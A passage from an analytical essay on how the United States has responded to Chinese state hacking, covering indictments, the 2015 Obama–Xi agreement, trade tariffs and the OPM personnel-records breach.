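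Xu Zewei's case also involves intelligence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a Shanghai company that hacked for the MSS. In February 2020 he allegedly told an MSS officer that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and the officer told him which virologists' and immunologists' mailboxes to copy. The university was researching COVID-19, and its research could have helped Chinese drug companies, the Chinese government's pandemic response, or both.

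Xu later allegedly took part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. At one of them, an international law firm, Xu and his accomplices allegedly searched mailboxes for information about specific American policymakers and government agencies, using terms such as "MSS" and "Chinese sources". Although the firm was a private company, this is the kind of information a spy service would want. The nine counts against Xu cover wire fraud, computer crimes and identity theft, but not economic espionage.

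Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan. After an Italian court approved his extradition in April 2026, Giorgia Meloni's government agreed to hand him over (Bloomberg, *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (NTD, *Italy Extradites to US a Chinese National Suspected of Hacking for Beijing*). Xu pleaded not guilty in Houston and insists that the police have the wrong man (Cluley, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*, 2026). His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large. In October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts (Greig, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, 2026).

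Prosecutors had first obtained Xu's indictment under seal. Hinck and Maurer explain that a public indictment embarrasses a foreign government immediately but warns the defendants not to travel, while a sealed one improves the chance of an arrest but has no public effect until it is unsealed. They describe a missed opportunity in April 2018, when Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch expelled them. Hinck and Maurer think the officers did not end up in an American court partly because the Justice Department had no sealed charges ready, though the officers also had diplomatic passports.

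### Whether indictments work

By the end of 2018, some lawyers had concluded that the charges were not deterring China. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, called the policy a "magnificent failure" on the public evidence. A hacker facing charges loses the ability to travel freely and perhaps some reputation, while China gains business secrets worth billions of dollars and a vast collection of data on Americans. Goldsmith and Williams saw no reason why such minor harm to a few individuals would change the Chinese government's calculation.

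The best evidence against Goldsmith and Williams was a widely reported fall in Chinese commercial hacking after the 2015 agreement, which some observers credited partly to the PLA indictment. Goldsmith and Williams thought two other explanations more likely: that Chinese hackers had become better at hiding, and that Xi's campaign against corruption had stopped officers from hacking for private clients. They also pointed out that several intrusions described in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise.

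Goldsmith and Williams's more serious criticism is that indictments can do harm. If the government announces huge thefts and then punishes almost nobody, other states may conclude that the United States cannot defend itself or is afraid to retaliate. They cite a Washington Post report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked sanctions meant to accompany the APT10 charges because he feared the sanctions would derail trade talks with China. They acknowledge that they judge the indictments largely in isolation, and that tariffs and secret operations might be having effects they cannot measure.

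John Demers, Carlin's successor at the National Security Division, replied for the government the following month. He defended public charges as one part of a wider policy, as the title of FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) indicates. That is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to evaluate, because officials can give indictments part of the credit if hacking falls and blame the other parts of the policy if it does not. The APT10 charges were brought without one of the most important of those other parts.

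Hinck and Maurer identified 24 cases between 2014 and 2019, with 195 counts against 93 foreigners. Seven were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Only about six of the defendants (6%) had ever been in police custody. Hinck and Maurer largely agree with Goldsmith and Williams that the charges did not appear to harm foreign governments enough to make them stop hacking.

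They disagree about whether deterrence is the right test. An indictment can support an official accusation with detailed evidence, which matters because security researchers often doubt accusations made without any. It can also satisfy victims, such as the American banks that pressed the government to respond publicly to Iranian attacks on their websites. Charges over those attacks followed in March 2016. Technical details in an indictment can help other companies recognise the same hackers, and public exposure may discourage contractors from working for an intelligence service. Charges can also give diplomats something to bargain with, as the PLA indictment did before the 2015 agreement, or give allies a set of facts to endorse.

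The evidence for these benefits is uneven. Allies did issue statements over APT10, and it is hard to imagine 12 governments agreeing on them without a detailed public case. Boyusec's closure is weaker evidence of disruption, since its staff could have moved to another contractor. The bank case shows that companies wanted charges, but not that the charges made them safer.

Hinck and Maurer also warn that once charges become routine, hackers may interpret their absence as permission. Goldsmith and Williams have the opposite worry, that charges without punishment signal weakness. Both could be right, in which case each new indictment for hacking a company makes the lack of charges for hacking government agencies more noticeable, while doing little to protect companies. The government cannot always bring charges, though, because prosecutors need evidence against named individuals that they can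 use in open court, and secret intelligence often does not qualify. Gathering usable evidence takes years. The PLA indictment, for example, came four years after hackers stole the pipe specifications from Westinghouse.

Diplomats also cannot simply order prosecutors to stop. Hinck and Maurer report that the Justice Department decides independently whether to bring charges, although a small group of officials from the White House and other departments may discuss when to announce them. This independence helps explain why prosecutors have sometimes brought charges when the rest of the government wanted to avoid a confrontation.

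For an individual hacker, the risk of arrest is small in any one year but can last a very long time. Ahmad Umar Agha, a member of the Syrian Electronic Army whom prosecutors first charged in 2014, received a 42-month sentence in October 2026 after more than a decade on the run (Kovacs, 2026, *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US*). This risk matters much more to a contractor who wants to holiday in Europe than to an officer who never leaves China. The officer's superiors, who choose the targets, usually do not appear in the indictment.

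## The 2015 sanctions threat, the agreement with China and later trade penalties

The charges against five officers in Shanghai did not penalise the companies that might have used the stolen secrets. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared to punish such companies under the cyber sanctions order, which Obama had signed in April and the Treasury had not yet used.

### The threat

On 30 August, the Washington Post's *U.S. developing sanctions against China over cyberthefts* (2015) reported, citing anonymous officials, that the United States was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from stolen American trade secrets. A decision might come within two weeks, shortly before Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington. One official said the companies would be large and multinational. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms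 for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies, some state-owned and some private.

Companies like these have far more to lose from sanctions than an army hacker does. Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury adviser, told the Post that sanctions would effectively put large global firms out of business, because most big financial institutions refuse to deal with anyone on the Treasury's list. The government could also keep more of its evidence secret than in a criminal trial. But it still had to work out which companies had gained from which thefts, and Paletta and Davis noted that this could be difficult. Prosecutors had the same problem in 2014, when they did not trace any stolen file to a Chinese company.

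Retaliation was the main risk. David Dollar, formerly the Treasury's top representative in Beijing, told Paletta and Davis that the United States would have to sanction major companies for the penalty to hurt, and that China might respond in kind. He doubted the White House would decide before the summit, and suggested that press coverage of the plan might help the two governments negotiate some rules, which is roughly what happened.

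Officials told the Washington Post that the sanctions would not be a response to the 2014 theft of federal personnel records, discovered in 2015, which they had judged to be traditional espionage. However, the severity of that breach helped persuade hesitant colleagues to support penalties for stealing from companies.

### Meng Jianzhu's visit

Ten days after the leak, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington as his special envoy. According to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), Meng's delegation met officials from the Departments of State, Treasury and Justice and the intelligence agencies between 9 and 12 September. Meng also saw the FBI director and had a "frank and open exchange" with Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. China's Foreign Ministry gave a warmer account, reported in The Diplomat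 (2015), in which Meng called for more trust and cooperation.

On Monday 14 September, an anonymous senior official told the Washington Post that there would be no sanctions before Xi arrived, and that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting the previous Friday. Emptywheel's blog post *Cyber-Unicorn Journalists Shocked the Unicorn Didn’t Appear, Again* (2015) quotes both this account and a Daily Beast report in which two official sources said that substantial disagreement remained. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Obama Warns China on Cyber Spying Ahead of Xi Visit*, the administration held back to avoid a diplomatic disaster. Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, noted that sanctions were still possible later.

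These accounts disagree about whether the United States held off on sanctions because China had made a concession or because the White House wanted a smooth summit. Both are probably true. The agreement 11 days later suggests that Meng had offered something, and the Americans had an obvious reason not to sanction China's largest companies the week before Xi arrived. The blog emptywheel argued more cynically that the reported threat was useful mainly for placating Congress and making the negotiations look tough.

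On 16 September, Obama told the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives, that he was ready to take "countervailing actions", according to a White House (2015) transcript. He called industrial espionage "an act of aggression that has to stop", but said in the same answer that he understood that China, like every state, would try to obtain state secrets and transcripts of his own meetings.

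### What the two presidents agreed

Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September. In the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the central commitment is that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The commitment applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

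The wording closely follows the American distinction between spying and commercial theft. Applied to some typical cases, it leaves out a great deal.

| Theft | Does the commitment cover it? |
|---|---|
| Army hackers copy a turbine design for a state-owned manufacturer | Yes |
| The same hackers copy the design for the navy's engineers | No, because they do not intend to help companies compete |
| Spies copy personnel files from a federal agency | No |
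| An employee takes paper files to a foreign competitor | No, because the theft does not involve hacking |
| Private hackers steal designs without their government's knowledge | No, though the government should help investigate |

The second case is easy to overlook. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) mentions the stolen designs of the F-35 fighter when describing the intellectual property theft that the agreement covers. But under the agreed wording, stealing those designs to build a better Chinese fighter would break the promise only if the thieves also meant to give companies a competitive advantage.

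Taken literally, Xi's spoken version of the promise was broader than the written one. According to the interpreter's English in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, and he did not mention commercial advantage. But he also said that China already opposed and combated the theft of commercial secrets, so he could make the promise without admitting that his government had ever stolen any.

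The agreement committed both governments to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and it created a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year, with a hotline for urgent cases. It included no inspections or penalties. China's participants in the dialogue included the Ministry of State Security, which ran its own hackers. In June 2016, according to Sanger, officials were still discussing how to set up the hotline. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016) records that after the third round of the dialogue that December, Rice again stressed to the Chinese side the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments.

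Sanctions were the only way to enforce the agreement. At the news conference, Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words. He said he had told Xi that the United States could sanction individuals and organisations, but not governments, for past or future thefts. A reporter asked Xi whether China would prosecute hackers who attacked American businesses and whether it would respond to sanctions with its own, but Xi did not directly answer either question. The Obama administration never imposed the sanctions it had prepared.

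### Counting the intrusions

The best public data on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye. It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye knew of 262 cases in which one of these groups had entered a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

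Monthly intrusions recorded by FireEye fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) put the post-agreement figure at about ten a month. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), private security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

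A long intrusion probably appears in FireEye's graph in every month that it lasted, because the graph shows "active" compromises and the 262 intrusions over the whole period would average fewer than seven a month if each were counted only once. If so, part of the fall could reflect victims finding and removing hackers who had been inside for years, as well as fewer new break-ins.

FireEye also did not separate commercial theft from other spying. Its counts include public bodies as well as companies, and it reported a decline across both. The agreement did not protect government agencies, so a fall in intrusions against them would suggest another cause. FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell the purpose of a theft without knowing who used the data. Navigation technology, for example, could be as useful to an army as to a manufacturer.

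Some hacking of companies continued. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, although FireEye did not see the groups take any data. Another group broke into an American software company in 2012, returned in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, and looked at files from the same project again in early 2016. FireEye's data came mostly from its customers' networks and would not include hackers who had learned to avoid its tools.

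### Why the numbers fell

The sanctions threat cannot have started the decline, because FireEye dates its beginning to mid-2014, well before Obama signed the sanctions order and more than a year before the leak. FireEye did see a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. The threat's clearest result was the agreement. Chinese officials had long rejected the American distinction between spying and commercial theft, but within four weeks of the leak China accepted a text based on that distinction.

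The 2014 charges fit the dates better, because prosecutors announced them in May and the decline began that summer. Kevin Mandia, whose company had publicly exposed the officers' unit in 2013 and later became part of FireEye, told Sanger that public pressure, including the charges, had reduced the attacks. John Carlin, whose division had brought the charges, said the study validated his strategy. Both men had an interest in this explanation. By June 2016 the unit seemed to be largely out of business, but its hackers had moved to other military, private and intelligence units, so many of them were presumably still hacking.

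Xi's changes at home fit the timing of the decline about as well. He began his anti-corruption campaign in early 2013 and took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014. Army officers who used state resources to hack for private clients now risked punishment in China, a much more serious threat than charges in Pittsburgh. Sanger reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that Xi's effort to control the military partly explained the decline. The main reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came at the end of 2015, so it could not have started the decline, but it may have prolonged it. A FireEye manager told FCW that merging such units takes time and might have caused an "administrative lull".

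The hacking may have declined less than it appeared to. American officials told Sanger that much of it had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could more easily present it as a search for national security secrets. FireEye described the remaining threat as less frequent but "more focused". It found that one group had switched to tools that were harder to detect after a 2014 report exposed its old ones. However, it found no coordinated change of method, and another group kept using the same tools against chemical companies throughout. The later APT10 charges are stronger evidence of hidden theft, because the alleged campaign continued through these years.

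Some groups also changed targets. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky described a burst of activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups whose tools used Chinese characters. One of them, Mirage, seemed to have switched from attacking the American energy industry to attacking Russian government and diplomatic targets.

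We cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the fall in hacking was due to the charges and how much to Xi's campaign, and the two may have worked together. Publicly naming army officers as thieves would have embarrassed Xi while he was trying to bring the army under control, and given him another reason to stop hacking that he had not ordered. The sanctions threat came too late to explain most of the fall. It secured a promise and perhaps a few months of reduced hacking, which was still a good result given that the United States never had to impose the sanctions.

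### The theft continues

American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR) published a report on Chinese trade practices. Asia Times quotes the report's finding that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American commercial networks for over a decade. Because the finding covers the whole period, it does not show how much of the theft took place after 2015. In an update that November, the USTR said the intrusions were continuing and had become more frequent and sophisticated. The same month, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

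The USTR had an interest in finding evidence of continuing theft, because by November it was defending tariffs it had already imposed and such evidence helped to justify them. But criminal cases support the general conclusion, since prosecutors dated some of Boyusec's alleged thefts to the months just after the agreement. The size of the rebound is much less certain, because neither the officials' statements nor the charges include monthly counts to compare with FireEye's.

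### The Section 301 findings

The March 2018 report came from an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act. The USTR made four findings against China:

- It pressured American companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market.
- It prevented them from negotiating technology licences on market terms.
- It directed and supported purchases of American companies to obtain their technology.
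- It hacked into American companies' networks for valuable business information.

The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* notes that the USTR found the hacking "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce. That finding allowed the USTR to respond but did not require it to.

In a memorandum of March 2018, Donald Trump directed the USTR to take action, including tariffs. He objected that stolen business information had also supported China's scientific progress and military modernisation, whereas Xi's promise in the 2015 agreement covered only theft meant to help companies compete. The United States could therefore base a trade penalty partly on theft from companies even where the agreement had not prohibited it.

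The first tariffs took effect that July, and the USTR added three more rounds over the next 14 months.

| Start | Value of Chinese goods a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $34 billion | 25% |
| August 2018 | $16 billion | 25% |
| September 2018 | $200 billion | 10%, raised to 25% in May 2019 |
| September 2019 | About $120 billion | 15%, halved in February 2020 |

### How much cyber theft mattered

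Cyber theft was one of the four legal grounds for the tariffs but probably had little effect on their size. The USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* estimates that China's unfair practices cost American companies $50 billion a year, which matches the value of the goods covered by the first two rounds of tariffs. According to Asia Times, Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser who helped design the tariffs, said that this estimate left out cyber theft. He put the losses from cyber theft alone at hundreds of billions of dollars.

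The later rounds had even less to do with hacking. The United States imposed the $200 billion round after China retaliated against the first tariffs, and Trump was also complaining about the trade deficit and Chinese industrial subsidies. The tariffs would very likely have happened without the cyber theft finding, since the other three findings would have been enough to start the dispute. Cyber theft did make the case easier to explain to the public, because stealing is easier to condemn than a licensing rule.

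In the Phase One trade agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it had in 2017. It also agreed to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft in its own law, but it did not repeat Xi's promise about hacking by the government. The tariffs mostly stayed in place. By December 2025 the USTR was investigating whether China had kept its Phase One commitments. ITIF, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to USTR for Its Section 301 Investigation of China’s Implementation* (2025) that China was not a reliable partner and did not intend to change.

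The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, concluded in 2023 that American importers had borne nearly the full cost of the tariffs, because Chinese exporters had hardly lowered their prices. Exporters in China lost sales, but most of them had no connection with hacking. American farmers also lost sales when China imposed tariffs on soybeans and other crops, and the US government paid them billions of dollars in compensation. The tariffs were therefore a very large but very poorly targeted penalty for cyber theft, since the agencies that had ordered the hacking paid nothing directly.

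### Fujian Jinhua

The United States took much more targeted action against Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company building a memory chip factory. According to prosecutors, employees at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American chipmaker, took confidential files with them when they moved to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. UMC then used the secrets to develop chip technology for Jinhua. Prosecutors valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion. Insiders had copied the files, so this was not state hacking, but the case shows what happened when Washington punished a company for allegedly benefiting from stolen secrets, as it had planned to do in 2015.

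The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 29 October 2018, and three days later the Justice Department made public charges of economic espionage against Jinhua, UMC and three individuals. Jinhua needed American equipment to make its chips. The equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled within months. The Commerce Department did not have to prove theft to list Jinhua. Its stated reason was that Jinhua's output, probably based on American technology, threatened the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems.

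The criminal case took much longer and achieved less. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua contested the charges, and had been on the Entity List for more than five years when, in February 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it for lack of evidence.

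## The 2015 theft of federal personnel records and the decision not to accuse China

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency, and in 2015 it also managed security-clearance checks for most other agencies. On 4 June that year it announced that hackers might have taken the records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Five weeks later it said they had also stolen background investigation files on 21.5 million people. Privately, American officials had little doubt that China was responsible, but the Obama administration never formally accused it.

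### Two intruders

The fullest public account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Democrats on the committee rejected at least part of it, as Robinson noted in *The final word on the OPM breach?* (2016). However, *Cyber Aware Case Study*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the same outline of events.

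The first traces of intruders date from 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Krebs on Security (2016) summarises the congressional committee's timeline from 20 March 2014, when a federal computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM and the team decided to watch the hacker to gather intelligence. While they watched, the hacker took manuals that described OPM's systems and identified their key users.

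On 7 May 2014 a second hacker logged in with the credentials of someone at KeyPoint, a company that carried out background checks for OPM, and installed malicious software and a back door. OPM did not notice. It was watching the first hacker, who had put keystroke-recording software on database administrators' computers and was getting close to the clearance files. On 27 May OPM removed the first hacker in an operation it called the "Big Bang". The second hacker stayed in OPM's systems for almost another year, until OPM found the first sign of the second intrusion on 15 April 2015.

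| What the hackers took | When | People affected | Likely use to a spy service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals for OPM's network | Spring 2014 | None directly | Finding the valuable databases |
| Background investigation files | July and August 2014 | 21.5 million | Recruitment and blackmail |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 4.2 million | Learning who does which job |
| Fingerprints | From late March 2015 | 5.6 million | Identifying officers who travel under false names |

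Many people were in more than one of these groups, so the total was about 22 million. The background files covered 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million who had not, mostly applicants' spouses and partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. OPM kept such poor logs that nobody will ever know exactly what the hackers took.

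The House Oversight Committee's staff concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft. According to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), OPM's inspector general had been warning about weak security since 2005. Federal rules had long required a second proof of identity for remote logins, and following them would have kept the second hacker from getting back in. OPM spent about $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, the least of the 24 agencies listed in an appendix to the committee's report.

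Federal News Network reported that the staff thought a group called Axiom had probably carried out the first intrusion and another called Deep Panda the second. Security companies had tied both groups to China. The staff based its view on the malware and methods the hackers used, evidence that supports a link to China but does not show who gave the orders.

### What the files were worth

Anyone who applies for a security clearance must complete a long form that helps the government judge whether a foreign power could recruit or blackmail them. Outside the Beltway's *Was China OPM Hack Fair Game?* quotes Ryan Evans, editor of the website War on the Rocks, who said his form covered his credit history, a dispute with a former employer, his closest friends and relatives, the foreigners he was close to and every foreign official he had met. Applicants must also report arrests and drug use. A foreign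 spy service could search millions of these forms for people with debts, grudges or relatives in China.

The files could also expose American spies. The CIA ran its own background checks, so OPM's files would include real diplomats but not CIA officers posing as them. An analyst in Beijing could check a list of American embassy staff for names missing from the files. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy mainly for this reason, according to a September 2015 Washington Post report that Krebs on Security cites.

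Robert Knake, who had left the National Security Council earlier that year, wrote *Placing the Office of Personnel Management Hack in Perspective* before OPM knew the clearance files had been stolen. He called the breach a big loss of personal information but not of intelligence, and listed five Chinese hacks he thought were worse. He added that his assessment could change if clearance forms turned out to have been taken. Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the NSA, called the files "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", and Michael Hayden said they would stay useful to China until the people in them grew too old to matter.

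Criminals could have used the same data for identity theft, but experts doubted that it would ever appear for sale. Data that sellers advertised as OPM's turned out to come from somewhere else. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that the thieves were working for a spy service.

### From discovery to silence

In the first weeks after the announcement, officials blamed China anonymously but avoided the question in public. At a conference on 24 June, Admiral Michael Rogers, director of the NSA, refused to discuss who was responsible and said the matter was with policymakers. The next day James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told the same conference that China was the "leading suspect". His office confirmed the remark but said the investigation was continuing, and the White House spokesman declined to comment on any suspect. A Chinese spokesman called it "absurd logic"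 for the United States to claim to know the answer while still investigating (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. intelligence chief*).

Some members of Congress were also careful about assigning blame. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in NPR's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015) that there was "a pretty good case" as to who was responsible, but that the administration should decide whether to name the culprit.

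On 21 July the Washington Post reported that the administration had decided not to publicly accuse China of the theft. In the story, which SBS carries online as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a senior official said, "We have chosen not to make any official assertions about attribution at this point." The same official suggested that the United States could still impose sanctions without publicly citing the breach, and then tell China privately that it was part of the reason.

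Ten days later the administration seemed more aggressive. Sanger (2015), in *U.S. Decides to Retaliate Against China's Hacking*, reported that the administration had concluded the theft was too large to treat as ordinary espionage and that it must retaliate, but could not agree how. Officials still had strict instructions not to name China. Obama had asked for more creative options because each one he had seen had an obvious problem.

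| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| A diplomatic protest, or expelling known Chinese agents | Largely symbolic |
| Economic sanctions | China could punish American companies in return |
| Criminal charges | A case could expose American spying inside China |
| Stealing or publishing equally valuable Chinese secrets | Risk of escalation |
| Breaching the system China uses to censor the internet | Risk of escalation, just before planned talks on rules for hacking |

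In *The United States' Feckless Cyber Deterrence Policy*, Goldsmith called Sanger's story "very damning" because the government had decided to act without knowing how, or whether to do so in public. The administration never announced any penalty for the breach.

### Why the administration stayed silent

The main reason officials gave publicly for not accusing China was that doing so could reveal how they knew it was responsible. According to the SBS version of the Post's story, the White House would not describe its evidence even in broad terms. The Post thought investigators had probably traced the intrusion and also intercepted foreign officials' communications. One official said the benefit of an accusation was too small to justify losing any ability to collect intelligence.

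Marcy Wheeler, who writes the blog emptywheel, did not believe this. In *The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015), she pointed out that the government had blamed North Korea for the Sony hack without publishing much proof and could have done the same with China. She was largely right about a simple accusation, since Clapper had already named China without revealing any evidence. But secrecy was a good reason not to bring criminal charges. Intelligence officials told Sanger that a prosecution might expose thousands of implants, software that American spies had hidden in Chinese networks.

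Officials also wanted to protect America's own freedom to spy. If the United States charged Chinese intelligence officers over the breach, one security official asked the Post, "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?" Knake made a similar argument about a proposal by John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to expel China's ambassador. In a post quoted by Outside the Beltway, Knake wrote that this would set a standard the United States would not want to meet itself. National security officials believed the country gained more from this kind of spying than it lost. Sanger's sources said the American implants in Chinese networks were meant to warn of attacks. Wheeler suspected in emptywheel's *In NYT's Fictional Presentation, China Pioneered the Collect It All Strategy* (2015) that they also collected the same sort of data China had taken from OPM.

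Finally, officials feared retaliation. Obama's aides had considered copying the sanctions he imposed on North Korea in January 2015, but a senior economic official told Sanger that the comparison "simply didn't work". North Korea was too isolated to retaliate economically, whereas the Commerce and Treasury departments could list many ways China could hurt American companies. Goldsmith had already argued in June, in *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, that the United States had more to lose than to gain from harsh sanctions. He predicted that any it imposed would be mainly for show at home.

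Wheeler went further and argued that the United States does not retaliate against countries big enough to fight back. She cited the 2014 Russian intrusion into White House and State Department networks. Officials privately traced it to hackers associated with the Russian government but did not mention this in public. American tolerance of espionage explains their silence at least as well, since the United States was already imposing sanctions on Russia over Ukraine and was clearly willing to confront it on other issues.

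Wheeler thought the real reason was embarrassment and weakness. China now knew who many American spies were and which officials had secrets to hide, and the United States needed time to protect them before it could risk a confrontation. The CIA's withdrawal of officers from Beijing makes this plausible, but the need for time would explain a delay of several months better than a silence that lasted for the rest of Obama's presidency.

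Fear of retaliation was probably one reason officials rejected sanctions so quickly, but it cannot be the only one. That same summer, the administration threatened to sanction Chinese companies over commercial theft, even though that carried much the same risk of retaliation. The OPM breach differed from commercial theft because American agencies did the same kind of spying and wanted to continue.

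### Whether government data is fair game

Several of the people who knew most about American spying thought China had done nothing unusual. Hayden told the Post he did not blame the Chinese "at all", and that as head of the NSA he would have taken the equivalent Chinese files "in a heartbeat" without having to ask the White House. He blamed the United States for failing to protect the data. Clapper said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Knake wrote that emerging norms made information on federal employees a legitimate target. Goldsmith thought the United States could "hardly go ballistic" over something it was almost certainly trying to do to Chinese officials, probably with success.

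Clapper repeatedly warned Congress about hypocrisy. When Schiff called for more international rules on spying, Clapper reminded the House Intelligence Committee of the saying about people in glass houses, The District Sentinel's *Spy Chief* reported. The transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 29 September, *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016), shows that he used the saying again when asked why the United States had not punished China for stealing fighter designs. John McCain, the committee's chairman, asked whether that made it acceptable for China to steal America's most important secrets, and called the answer "astounding". News reports, including one quoted in Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015), connected Clapper's second remark with the OPM breach instead of the fighter designs.

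Critics of the decision not to accuse China mostly accepted that the theft was espionage but thought the United States should punish it anyway. Catherine Lotrionte, who directed an institute on law and security at Georgetown University, argued that other governments would keep treating such thefts as acceptable until the United States took a position against them. According to *Hacks and Attacks* (Sen, 2015), she wanted a formal protest, sanctions, frozen assets, an end to some business ties and the expulsion of officials. "We haven't deterred anyone," she said (The Christian Science Monitor, *US retaliation for OPM hack could set precedent in global cyberconflict*).

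Some senators agreed. Susan Collins, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee, saw "a lot of deterrence value" in showing that the United States knew who its adversary was (Reuters' *US Unlikely to Blame China Publicly Over OPM Data Breach* (2015)). At the September hearing, McCain said that adversaries saw American responses as "timid and ineffectual". Kelly Ayotte, another Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do about the files on 21 million people. Clapper called the stolen data "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years" and described efforts to teach victims how to protect themselves. Ayotte replied that China was not seeing a response and predicted that its bad behaviour would continue.

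People on both sides shared some of the same worries. At the June conference where he saluted the hackers, Clapper also said that such thefts would continue until the United States created "both the substance and psychology of deterrence" (Garamone, in *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*, 2015). Knake thought the data was a legitimate target, yet he told the Post that restraint could encourage more hacking of government networks, where hackers could now steal far more than any Cold War spy could. At the event with Lotrionte, he said that Obama, through his new sanctions order, had effectively told China it could steal personal data for traditional espionage without facing economic sanctions. An act can be normal between states and still be worth discouraging, so Knake and Clapper may have been right on both points.

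Wheeler does not fit on either side. She complained that officials were inventing a principle to hide their weakness, not that silence would invite more hacking. Her reason was that the 2014 charges over emails about trade disputes had punished something that American agencies also do.

James Joyner, who runs Outside the Beltway and was probably among the victims, objected instead that the files were not proper intelligence. He accepted that spies may try to learn a rival's plans and weapons, but argued that almost nobody in OPM's database made policy and that the forms revealed no policy. He called collecting such data on this scale, and especially spreading it, "arguably an act of war". He softened this view when he learned that the database that criminals were offering as OPM's probably came from another agency.

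Joyner's argument is weak when applied to the clearance holders, because finding people to recruit is one of a spy service's oldest jobs. It is stronger for the 1.8 million spouses, partners and others who had never applied for a clearance. William Barr later used a similar argument to justify the Equifax charges. One senior intelligence official told Sanger in 2015 that the size of the OPM operation had "clearly" changed its nature. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, told the Senate that the OPM breach and two other recent intrusions were "not just espionage of convenience". But nobody proposed a number of records above which espionage would become unacceptable, and American agencies would have had to respect any such limit too.

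The claim that not accusing China encouraged more theft is hard to test. Chinese soldiers allegedly stole similar data from Equifax two years later, as Lotrionte and Ayotte would have expected. But a spy service that had benefited so much from OPM's files would have wanted Equifax's too, and an official accusation might not have deterred it.

### What followed

If the United States carried out any of the covert operations that Sanger described, they have remained secret. By September 2015, Clapper was speaking more cautiously about who was responsible. He told the Senate that attribution involves establishing where an intrusion came from, who was at the keyboard and who ordered it, and that the agencies had "differing degrees of confidence" about each in the OPM case.

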